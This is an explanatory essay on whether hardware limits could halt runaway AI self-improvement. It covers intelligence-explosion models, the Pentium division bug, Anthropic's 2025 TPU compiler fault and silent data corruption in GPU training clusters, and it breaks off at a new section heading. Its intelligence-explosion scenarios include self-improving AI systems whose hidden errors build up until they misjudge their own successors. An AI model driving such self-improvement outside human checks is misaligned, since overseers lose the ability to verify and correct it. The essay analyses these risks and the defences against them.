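# Could hardware stop runaway AI self-improvement? Computing shortages, hardware errors and heat

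## How self-improvement could run away, and how hardware could stop it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then does the same with more skill. If each gain comes sooner than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion. But AI systems run on chips, which cost money, take months to make, draw electricity, give off heat and occasionally return wrong results. People have long asked whether these limits would stop or slow an intelligence explosion, and the question has recently become a practical one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

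### Good's argument

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

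Hardware comes into Good's thinking only at the edges. In a passage that the website organism.earth reproduces, Good guessed that computers would reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, and that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", meaning that it would do a great many calculations at once. That was a fair guess about modern AI. Developers train and run most large AI models on GPUs, chips that do thousands of simple calculations side by side. (The wider term "accelerator" covers GPUs and similar chips.)

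The word "unquestionably" makes the argument too strong, because even if a machine can design a better one, each further improvement may be harder to make. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find or the process runs short of something it needs. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is then applied to its own code. It might speed itself up by 20% the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds gain nothing.

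### What each round has to yield

A small example shows why self-improvement might stall or run away. Suppose a company runs AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, and they work only on making AI software more efficient. After twelve months they have doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. How long this larger workforce takes to double efficiency again depends on how much more work the second doubling needs than the first.

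| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubled workforce finishes it in the same amount of time, so progress stays steady. If the work triples each time, progress slows, and the fifth doubling takes five years. If the work grows by only half each time, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

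Economists summarise this with one number, r, the "returns to research effort". In the simplest version, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Chan and colleagues set out the same three outcomes: progress fades when r is below 1, holds steady when r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. The accelerating row of the table has an r of about 1.7, and the fading row about 0.6. The value of r may not stay constant, and a company that has used up the easy discoveries could move from the top row towards the bottom one.

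*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells a version of the argument that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, about chips instead of software. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The time keeps halving, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field believes growth would follow such a curve all the way. The model is useful for describing part of the growth. The infinity is a sign that something the model leaves out must limit growth first, and hardware is an obvious candidate.

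### Three loops and one unit

An AI system could improve more than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ mainly in how long each cycle takes.

In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways of using a finished model. The main delay is training the next model, which takes about three months, although smaller adjustments to an existing model are much faster. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research that engineers now do at Nvidia, which designs AI chips, at TSMC, which manufactures them, and at ASML, which makes the machines that print them. A better design helps only after a factory has adopted it and produced a stock of new chips, which takes many months. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and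 running the factories, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

The software loop could in principle run away without the other two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes this case, a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers.

Forethought gives rough odds that each loop, once fully automated, would be strong enough to accelerate by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. The chip production figure is based on the reasoning that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so if they also improve the robots at all, output more than doubles. These odds are judgements, not measurements, and they leave out regulation and war. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest. If a chip shortage stalled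 the software loop, the other loops could still supply more chips, but only as fast as factories allow.

(Yampolskiy would not have counted all of this as recursive. On the 2015 definition, a system that buys more memory has become bigger without becoming any better at improving itself; it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Forethought counts the chip-production loop because AI does the building.)

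Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in arithmetic operations. Gains from software and gains from chips can be compared using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. A company with 10,000 GPUs that doubles the efficiency of its software has the same effective compute as a company with 20,000 GPUs and the old software. Because the numbers get large, people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000.

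Software gains on this scale have already happened. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. That is a gain of nearly three orders of magnitude without extra chips. But the estimate covers only one small, old model, and they note that a fuller account would have to look at other abilities and at whether the savings are the same at larger scales.

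### Ceiling, speed limit, interruption

Hardware could hinder the accelerating company in the table in several ways, which people often conflate when they argue about the subject.

A ceiling is a level that progress cannot pass. Suppose no possible software could be more than 32 times as efficient as the version the company started with. The company would reach that limit after five doublings, a little over three years in, and then stop improving. Progress would speed up until that point, so an explosion can happen even if there is a ceiling. The important question is how high the ceiling is. Ord lists several candidates at very different levels, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the energy of a single star. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* allows that progress could also slow well below any physical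 limit because of diminishing returns or regulation.

A speed limit caps the pace of improvement but not how far it can go. Suppose that training a new model takes at least six months, however many researchers the company can run. The doublings then take 12, 9 and 6.8 months, and after that six months each. The company has stopped accelerating but still improves fourfold every year. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one round of the loop the generation time, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shrink it to zero. If it has a minimum, later progress depends on how much each round adds. A fixed percentage per round gives steady exponential growth, and a fixed amount gives linear growth. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and sketches a scenario in which progress speeds up from a human pace to a machine pace, continues at that pace, and finally levels off below a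 ceiling.

A shortage of chips also usually slows self-improvement rather than stopping it, because chips can be reused, unlike fuel. In a month, a given stock can run only so many AI researchers, test only so many ideas and train only so many models, and these three uses compete for the same chips.

An interruption is a fault that delays the process. If a hardware failure destroys two months of work during the third round, the third doubling takes 8.8 months and every later one arrives two months late, but nothing else in the row changes. A fault that recurs in every round is, in practice, a speed limit. A fault that nobody notices may do more than cause a delay, because the next generation of systems gets built on top of it.

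For each case below, from a faulty 1994 processor to the laws of physics, we ask whether it is a ceiling, a speed limit or an interruption, and how large it is compared with the possible gains from self-improvement.

### The older dispute

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises a talk by Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman on how hardware could limit an intelligence explosion. They argued that the first human-level AI might arrive as soon as its hardware was barely affordable. There would then be little spare computing power for running extra copies, and the explosion could go no faster than the growth of hardware. If the software took decades longer to invent, hardware would have improved greatly in the meantime. The first system could then run in many copies at once, and the explosion would be sudden. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang".

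The talk could not establish which of these worlds is real. A recent estimate by Chan and colleagues suggests it is the overhang. They calculate that if AI systems reach expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer already has enough compute for the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether that would hold them back.

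In January 2011 Sandberg asked members of an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He offered seven candidates: economic growth, available investment, gathering evidence by experiment, software complexity, demand for hardware relative to supply, bandwidth (how much data can move between parts of a system in a given time), and signal delays due to the speed of light. He did not claim that any of these would prevent an intelligence explosion.

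Two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, replied as if he had. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), they went through the list and dismissed every item. They limited their case to a rise from human level to between 100 and 1,000 times human level, and they argued as follows about hardware.

- **Supply of machines.** If the first human-level system needs a world-class supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds of copies of the machine, though probably not a million within a couple of years. That would dampen the start. Hardware costs would then fall, more copies would run, and the copies would help design better hardware, so the explosion would come anyway. If the first system needs only modest hardware, there is no delay at all.
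- **Bandwidth.** Research divides into many separate problems, so AI systems would rarely sit idle waiting to talk to one another. Inside a single system, bandwidth might limit the size of its working memory. But neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, which leaves room to speed up the whole system by several orders of magnitude first.
- **Light-speed delay.** The brain uses slow chemical signals because evolution had no silicon or copper to work with. Replacing them might give a thousandfold speed-up, which would already count as an explosion. For the speed of light to spoil this, the brain would have to sit at the limit of its chemistry and close to the limit of physics at once, and they thought that coincidence implausible.

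The argument about the brain shows that neurons are nowhere near the fastest way to send a signal, but not that anyone could build a machine that thinks like a person and runs a thousand times faster. Loosemore and Goertzel never consider how much electricity such a machine would draw, how it would get rid of its heat or how often its parts would fail. Their argument about supply, that "the explosion would come anyway", assumes that the chip-design and chip-production loops have an r above 1, and they offer no data for that.

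Loosemore and Goertzel also define an explosion loosely. They would call even a century-long climb "an explosion of sorts," so a limit on speed is hardly an objection to their argument. In a comment printed with the 2012 book version of their paper, the futurist Peter Bishop complained that they never say how fast is explosive. He thought further development of machine intelligence was probable, but that no one could know whether it would be explosive.

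*On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) argues that all software needs hardware for memory, communication and processing, so the physical limits on hardware also limit software, and no future type of computer will escape them. It adds that more complex systems have more components and need more matter, so intelligence depends on matter too. The argument that such limits exist is hard to fault, but it is almost no use for forecasting, because Yampolskiy deliberately left out the numbers and conceded that we are probably very far from the limits. A system that came anywhere near them would still look superintelligent to us.

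Sandberg had asked about a speed limit and Yampolskiy had shown that there is a ceiling, but Loosemore and Goertzel could have accepted both without changing their conclusion. The discussion hardly touched on interruptions. Yampolskiy did worry that small undetected errors might accumulate from one generation of a self-improving system to the next, but he had software bugs in mind, and chips can have bugs too.

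## The Pentium division bug and errors shared by every chip

The best-known chip bug is in the Pentium, a processor that Intel began selling in 1993. Very occasionally, it gave a wrong answer when dividing two numbers, without any sign of an error. This was a shared design error, a mistake built into every copy of a chip or program. Nearly every Pentium that Intel shipped before 1995 therefore gave the same wrong answer to the same division. If an AI system improved itself on thousands of identical chips with such an error, repeating a calculation on a second chip would not reveal the mistake.

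### How the Pentium divided

In school long division, you find the answer one digit at a time, and each digit has to be exactly right. The Intel 486, the Pentium's predecessor, divided this way in binary, one bit at a time. For the Pentium, Intel chose SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who came up with it independently in the late 1950s. It produces two bits at a time, which makes division twice as fast.

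SRT division allows negative digits, so later digits can correct one that is slightly too high. In 870 divided by 30, for example, the usual first digit is 2. If you write 3 instead, you subtract 90 from 87 and carry −3 to the next step, where it becomes −30. The next digit is then −1, and the answer is 3 tens minus 1, or 29. A first digit of 4 would be too high to correct, because you would carry −330, and even an endless row of −9s can make up only 300.

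Since the digit only has to be close, the chip can look it up in a table using rough values. The Pentium worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and repeated these steps:

1. Look up the next digit, q, using the first few bits of the remainder and of the divisor.
2. Subtract q times the divisor from the remainder.
3. Multiply what is left by 4 to get the new remainder, and start again.

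If p is the remainder, d the divisor and q the next quotient digit, each round replaces p with 4(p − qd). In *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (1997), the mathematician Alan Edelman explains that p must stay between −8d/3 and 8d/3. Each digit counts for a quarter as much as the one before it, so the remaining digits can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3. If the remainder is larger than 8d/3, even choosing 2 for every digit cannot use it up.

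The digits that keep the remainder within this range are as follows (negative remainders mirror them):

| Remainder divided by divisor | Digits that work |
|---|---|
| 5/3 to 8/3 | 2 |
| 4/3 to 5/3 | 1 or 2 |
| 2/3 to 4/3 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 or 1 |
| 0 to 1/3 | 0 |

Edelman calls it a popular misconception that SRT division is self-correcting. Where the ranges overlap, the chip can pick either of two digits, and later digits make up the difference. But if it picks a digit that isn't allowed, later digits can't correct the error.

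### A division that goes wrong

The Pentium's table has 2,048 cells. Many lie outside the range a remainder can reach, and Intel filled those with 0. But five cells just inside the upper edge of that range, where the remainder is almost 8/3 of the divisor, also held 0 when they should have held 2.

In *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, the chip designer Tim Coe describes how he worked out what was wrong without owning a Pentium. Another engineer had posted a list of 23 numbers whose reciprocals the chip got wrong. Coe wrote some of them out in binary, inferred from the pattern how the divider must work, and predicted that 4195835 divided by 3145727 would fail especially badly. Then he drove to a computer shop and tried the division on a demonstration machine.

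The chip first shifts both numbers by powers of two so that the divisor lies between 1 and 2. The dividend becomes 1.0004 and the divisor just under 1.5, so the remainder must stay below 4. (The running answers given here are adjusted for the shifting.) The first digit is 1, which gives a running answer of 2, much too high. The next six digits are all −1 and, as intended, bring the answer down to 1.5, 1.375, 1.344, 1.336, 1.3340 and then 1.3335, which is slightly too low.

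| Step | Remainder, correct chip | Digit | Answer so far | Remainder, faulty Pentium | Digit | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.986 | 2 | 1.333740 | 3.986 | 2 | 1.333740 |
| 9 | 3.943 | 2 | 1.333801 | 3.943 | 0 | 1.333740 |
| 10 | 3.771 | 2 | 1.333817 | −0.229 | 0 | 1.333740 |
| 11 | 3.083 | 2 | 1.333820 | −0.917 | −1 | 1.333738 |

In step 9 the faulty chip reads one of the five bad cells and subtracts nothing. Multiplying by 4 then gives a remainder of 15.77, but the circuit can only hold values from −8 to 8, so the number wraps around to 15.77 − 16, or −0.229. The chip does the remaining steps correctly, but because it starts them from a wrong remainder, it ends at 1.333739069 instead of 1.333820449. Multiplying the wrong answer by 3145727 gives 4195579, which is 256 too low. Cleve Moler, in MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, suggests that the best description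 of the error is "about 61 parts per million."

The chip found the right digit in step 8, even though the remainder was larger than in step 9. To save time, the Pentium estimates the remainder before each lookup instead of working it out in full. It stores the remainder as two numbers, cuts both down to their first few bits and adds those, so the estimate can be up to 0.25 too low. In step 8 the estimate was 3.75, and the table cell for that value correctly held a 2. In step 9 the estimate was 3.875, which is one cell higher, where the 2 was missing.

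Only about one random division in nine billion goes wrong, even though five of the 2,048 cells are bad. Edelman proves that the chip can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor has ones in the fifth to tenth binary places after the point. Reaching a bad cell also takes at least nine steps, and by then the first digits of the answer are already correct.

### Five missing entries or sixteen

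Intel explained in 1994 that a script had left out a few entries when it loaded the finished table into the chip's design. The number usually reported was five. For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff removed the metal layers from a Pentium, read the table off the transistors under a microscope, and found 16 entries missing. Divisions can reach only five of them, so the other eleven have no effect.

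Shirriff also thinks that Intel's explanation is wrong, or at least misleading. The gaps follow a straight line on the plot of the table, which a copying accident would not produce. Because the chip's estimate of the remainder can be too low, the designers had to lower some of the boundaries between digits by 1/8 to leave a margin. They should have left the top boundary where it was, but the gaps are where they would be if the designers had lowered it too. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt had raised the same suspicion in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995), without opening up a chip.

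Engineers could have caught a copying error by comparing the chip with the intended table. The Pentium had a built-in circuit for this, which ran through every table input and computed a checksum. Shirriff points out that the circuit was useless here because the table held exactly what its designers intended. At the time, the programmer Mike Schmit told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that the bug did not change his confidence in Intel's engineers and "wasn't a conceptual design error", which Shirriff's account contradicts.

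### How Nicely found the fault

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) on several computers at once. Nicely recalls in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011) that he added a Pentium to the group in March 1994. In June, one of his totals disagreed with a published value. He spent the summer looking for mistakes in about 3,000 lines of his own code, found a bug in his compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) and thought he had solved the problem.

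In October he found a new discrepancy between the Pentium's and a 486's results for the same sum of reciprocals, far larger than rounding could explain. He traced it to a single pair of primes and found the Pentium got 1/824633702441 wrong. A second Pentium, with a motherboard from another manufacturer, made the same error, but a 486 with the same type of data connection did not. When a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, also made the error, he was certain that the fault was in the chip.

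Nicely had built a second check into his program from the start. It computed each reciprocal again to many more decimal places, using whole-number arithmetic. But that code still used the chip's ordinary division in a few places, so its results were also wrong, and the two sums differed by less than the rounding error he expected. Because both methods relied on the same chip, the check missed the error, which he found using the 486 instead.

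### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

Intel had already found the bug in its own tests in mid-1994 and considered it trivial. Assuming random numbers and 1,000 divisions a day, it estimated that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) put the figure at once every 24 days.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, mostly because IBM assumed that users do far more divisions. IBM, which sold a competing processor, put the error rate at one in 100 million divisions, about 90 times Intel's figure. It also assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, 4,200 times as many as Intel, based on a spreadsheet user who spends 15 minutes a day recalculating at about 5,000 divisions per second. The analyst Linley Gwennap objected in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994) that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions with the same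 numbers, which cannot produce new errors.

IBM had a good point that the numbers people actually use are more likely than random ones to trigger the bug. When a computer works out 4.1 − 1.1, it gets a number very slightly below 3, which in binary contains the long row of ones that can trigger the bug when the number is used as a divisor. A Pentium dividing random numbers without pause would make an error about every 75 minutes, but when Pratt started with 1 and applied random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, errors appeared every few minutes. When he divided small whole numbers after reducing them by a millionth, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

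Nicely sided mostly with Intel. About a million people had used Pentiums for more than a year, and none had noticed anything wrong. For five years his college kept two flawed machines in public use and offered a reward to anyone who ran into an error without deliberately setting it up, and nobody ever collected it. But people rarely notice an error that gives no signal, and Nicely acknowledged that users might just be extremely sloppy. The dispute shows that a design error's failure rate depends on how much a system calculates and with what numbers, so an estimate for office spreadsheets is a poor guide to the rate for an AI system.

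### The recall and the repairs

At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December 1994 IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and about a week later Intel agreed to replace every flawed chip on request. Intel's 1994 annual report lists a pretax charge of $475 million for the flaw. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), this was an estimate that covered unsold stock as well as replacements. The Moscow Times' *'Minor' Chip Flaw* reported that Intel still earned $372 million that quarter, down from $594 million a year earlier.

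Intel fixed the bug by filling all the unused cells of the table with 2s, so that no division could hit an empty one. This also removed the jagged edge between the used and unused cells, and Shirriff found that the corrected circuit needed about a third fewer terms than the faulty one. The repair was simple, but new chips take time to make. Gwennap reported that Intel would start shipping corrected Pentiums in volume in January 1995, about seven months after finding the bug.

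Software could help sooner. Coe, Moler and several others worked with Intel on a program that checks each divisor before the chip divides. If the divisor looks risky, the program multiplies both numbers by 15/16, which leaves the answer unchanged but moves the divisor out of danger. (Moler had first proposed 3/4, but that turns a risky divisor just below 1.5 into another risky one just below 1.125.) Gwennap estimated that the check slows programs by under 5%, and Nicely estimated perhaps 20%, depending on the program being run.

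For the self-improving company in the opening example, even a 20% slowdown would undo only about a third of one doubling in efficiency. Switching off the chip's floating-point unit, the circuit that contains the faulty divider, would have undone two to three doublings, because Nicely estimated that it made programs five to ten times slower.

Intel could also fix some bugs in later chips by changing their microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out a chip's more complicated instructions. The original Pentium's microcode could not be changed after manufacture, but the Pentium Pro of 1995 could load corrections each time the computer started. Shirriff writes that Intel had added this feature for testing and, after the division affair, saw its value for fixing bugs. Intel has since used such patches against problems as serious as Spectre, a security flaw in modern processors.

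Checking designs beforehand is harder, because there are far too many divisions to test them all. Nicely counted about 2 × 10^47 possible pairs of numbers at the Pentium's highest precision, of which roughly 3 × 10^37 give a wrong answer. Intel ran more than a trillion test divisions while studying the bug, a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Edelman describes two better methods that researchers published in 1995. William Kahan wrote a test program that concentrates on numbers near the boundaries between digits, where mistakes are most likely. Randal Bryant used a computer to check the table logically and confirm that every possible remainder stays within the permitted range. Bryant's method is an example of formal verification, which proves that a design meets its specification for all inputs instead of testing only some.

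A proof can be wrong if it rests on a false assumption or was done carelessly. Pratt argued that proofs checked by hand can do more harm than good, because engineers who trust one see little reason to check it by machine. He also noted that nobody writes a test for a table entry that they believe no division can reach. Robert Colwell, who led the design of the Pentium Pro, blamed the bug on a faulty proof. He said engineers had shrunk the table to save space and "proved" that this was safe, so the testers did not look closely. Shirriff doubts this story because the faulty circuit still had eight unused rows that anyone trying to save space would have removed.

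### Identical chips in a self-improving system

Now suppose that an AI company trains and runs all its AI researchers on one type of chip, and that the chip has an error like the Pentium's. Having the researchers check one another's calculations would not help. The Pentium bug is deterministic, so the same two numbers give the same wrong answer every time on every copy. A hundred AI researchers could repeat a calculation and agree unanimously on the wrong result. (When a single chip is defective, by contrast, the others can outvote it.)

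A large system would also run into the error often. At one error per nine billion random divisions, a system doing a billion of them per second would get a wrong answer about every nine seconds. The effect depends on the work. Nicely needed his sums correct to many digits, so one bad reciprocal spoiled them, but an error of 61 parts per million in one of a large calculation's billions of steps may well have no visible effect.

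But the same scale makes the error easier to find. If the company redid 1% of those divisions on a chip of a different design, it would find a wrong one after about 15 minutes on average. Nicely recommended running a calculation twice if lives depend on it, using systems with different processors, operating systems and software. After the Pentium affair he ran into more than fifty other machine errors, such as defective memory, and in several cases his only clue was that a second machine gave a different result.

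Redoing everything would take half of the company's computing power, or one full doubling, while redoing a sample would take very little. The main difficulty is that different chips round numbers slightly differently, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as an error, and a small enough fault can go undetected. The company also needs a second design that does not contain the same mistake.

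### Errors that build up over generations

The undetected errors that Yampolskiy worried about could get worse over time, though a single chip bug does not get worse by itself. Testing removes the bugs that visibly harm a system, but harmless ones are very hard to detect, so they pass from each generation to the next, as mutations do. They build on one another, and once there are enough of them, the system may malfunction, break down completely or start to misjudge the quality of its own successors. A wrong result from a chip could enter a design and pass to later generations just as a software bug can.

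Misjudging successors is the most dangerous of these outcomes, because testing keeps the other errors in check. As long as the tests work, a company can keep its old model and adopt a new one only if it does better. The company then rejects any new model that a fault has made worse, and a fault that makes no difference does no harm yet. Living things are an encouraging comparison, because they have accumulated mutations for billions of years without dying out, as natural selection keeps removing the harmful ones.

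Whether errors pile up depends on how many testing catches. If each generation adds ten hidden errors and testing then finds half of all those present, the number left over rises from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 and levels off at 10. If testing finds only a tenth of them, the number levels off at 90. It grows without limit only if each generation adds errors that testing can never find. Yampolskiy doesn't estimate how many errors each generation adds or what share testing finds, so the argument describes a possible way to fail but not how likely it is.

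Tests that run on the same chips as the system, or that the system writes for itself, are the most likely to have permanent blind spots. To avoid this, a company could keep a fixed set of old tests and run them on different hardware. It could also formally verify critical parts of the software. Formal verification is feasible for something as small as a division table, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a good AI researcher does.

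### A compiler fault at Anthropic

In 2025 a shared error of this type affected Claude, Anthropic's widely used AI model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One was in a compiler for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The error was in software, but it could affect every TPU running code from that compiler.

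Claude writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one of the likelier ones. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU system sometimes dropped the most likely token. This happened because the model computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, while the compiler had switched some of the later operations to 32 bits, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround.

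In late August 2025 they rewrote this part of the code to fix the precision problem properly, and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. The workaround had also been hiding another fault, which they didn't know about. The system used an approximate search to find the most likely tokens quickly. This search is supposed to make mistakes only about unlikely tokens, but the compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results.

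The fault was much harder to diagnose than the Pentium's. It appeared only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, and it also depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks missed the problem, as did an initial trial of the change on a small group, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake and test scores vary a good deal. Diagnosis was harder still because the two other faults were causing different symptoms at the same time and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read.

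Anthropic investigated after users complained. On 4 September it went back to the earlier code for Claude Haiku 3.5, the one model where it confirmed the bug, and on 12 September it did the same for Claude Opus 3. The engineers isolated the fault in a short program that failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, much as Nicely had compared a Pentium with a 486. They then replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient, and began working with the compiler's developers on a fix. Anthropic also said it would use more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

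This is a small example of what Yampolskiy feared, with one hidden error covering up another and tests that missed both the error and its effects. It was also over in less than three weeks, because Anthropic still had the old code and could compare different types of processor. Intel needed about seven months to get corrected chips into production. Either delay would be a short interruption for a self-improving system, compared with the years that the opening example takes to run. But both periods are counted from when somebody noticed that something was wrong. Anthropic had customers to complain about bad answers, while a company whose AI researchers work mostly for one another would have fewer outsiders to report problems.

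## Chips that silently miscalculate during AI training

The Pentium's error was in every copy of the chip, but a defect can also affect a single chip while thousands of identical ones work correctly. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error. Comparing the result with a working chip's would reveal the error, but doing every calculation twice would double the computation. Because a training run combines the results of thousands of GPUs at every step, one defective chip can affect the whole model.

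### Why a bad chip can pass its tests

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of defect that cause errors only some of the time. In the first, a point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1. A point stuck at 0 causes no error when it should be 0 anyway, so errors depend on the data. In the second, a signal has become slightly slow. It usually arrives in time, but at a different voltage, clock speed or temperature it may arrive too late, and the chip then uses a wrong value.

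Chips also develop these defects with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the data centres of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months, a tenth within six months, and 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time.

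Such a fault can be hard to catch. A second group at ByteDance (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*) trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of AI training, and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct answer was about −8.6 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they scaled the inputs up or down, the errors appeared only within certain ranges.

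Most memory in these machines has error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal when a stored bit has changed. But if the chip miscalculates and then stores the wrong answer, the codes can't detect the mistake. Zheng and colleagues also found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in temperature, clock speed or error counters.

In 2025 Meta put the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. The rate of random bit flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays, had fallen to about one per million. Meta doesn't give a time period for either figure, so they are safest read as shares of devices. On that reading, a cluster of 100,000 chips would contain about 100 that silently miscalculate, and would have only about a one in ten chance of containing even one with a random bit flip. A defective chip also stays in the cluster until someone finds it, whereas a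 random flip is over after one calculation.

Reported rates of silent errors in real training runs are roughly consistent. Google estimated that these errors disturbed the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to them in 54 days of training Llama 3, or 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, which would be about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

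Most of these figures cover only the errors that people noticed. Only three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance caused a visible failure. Even visible errors take time to explain. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that numerical errors interrupted 37 times. All 37 interruptions came from seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days.

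### How one error spreads through a training step

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest form of large-scale training, every GPU holds a copy of the model and repeats these steps:

1. In the forward pass, it runs the model on its own share of the text and works out the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted that text.
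2. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find the gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to change each weight to reduce the loss.
3. All GPUs average their gradients.
4. Every copy of the model changes its weights by the same amount.

An error on one GPU reaches the others in the third step. The worst case is "not a number", or NaN, the value a chip returns for an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the average becomes NaN on every GPU, and so do the weights unless the software skips the update. According to Meta, this can halt a whole cluster. Engineers then rerun the job on smaller and smaller groups of machines until they isolate the bad one. If they restart from a checkpoint with the same machines, the job will eventually fail again.

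The other possibility is a gradient that is wrong but looks plausible. Many training runs use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the size of the number) and seven for its digits. Suppose the correct gradient for some weight is 0.001. Flipping the last bit changes it by less than 1%, but flipping one particular exponent bit multiplies it by 256, giving 0.256. Averaging that with the correct value from 999 other GPUs would give a gradient about a quarter too large. The training run would not crash, and every copy of the model would receive the same wrong update. Meta warns that such errors can build up for weeks or months while training seems to progress.

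A flip in the highest exponent bit would turn a gradient of 0.001 into about 3.4 × 10^35. This is still a valid number, but its square is too large for even a 32-bit format, so the chip records the square as infinity. This disrupts gradient clipping, a standard safeguard against overly large updates. The software squares and adds up all the gradients to measure their overall length, and if the length is over a limit, it multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the length. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that an infinite length makes this factor zero. Clipping then sets every gradient to zero, including the correct ones, and the weights change only through momentum from earlier steps. In a large cluster, one bad chip could therefore waste the work of thousands of others for that step, although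 Altenbernd and colleagues tested only a single GPU.

Engineers tend to blame the software first. Zheng and colleagues describe a run at ByteDance in which the loss shot up. The team restarted it repeatedly from the same checkpoint. The second run failed like the first, the third and fourth were fine, and the fifth and sixth failed, but at different steps. A bug in the code would normally appear at the same step each time, so the team stopped the job and looked for a defective GPU.

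### Faulty servers beside healthy ones

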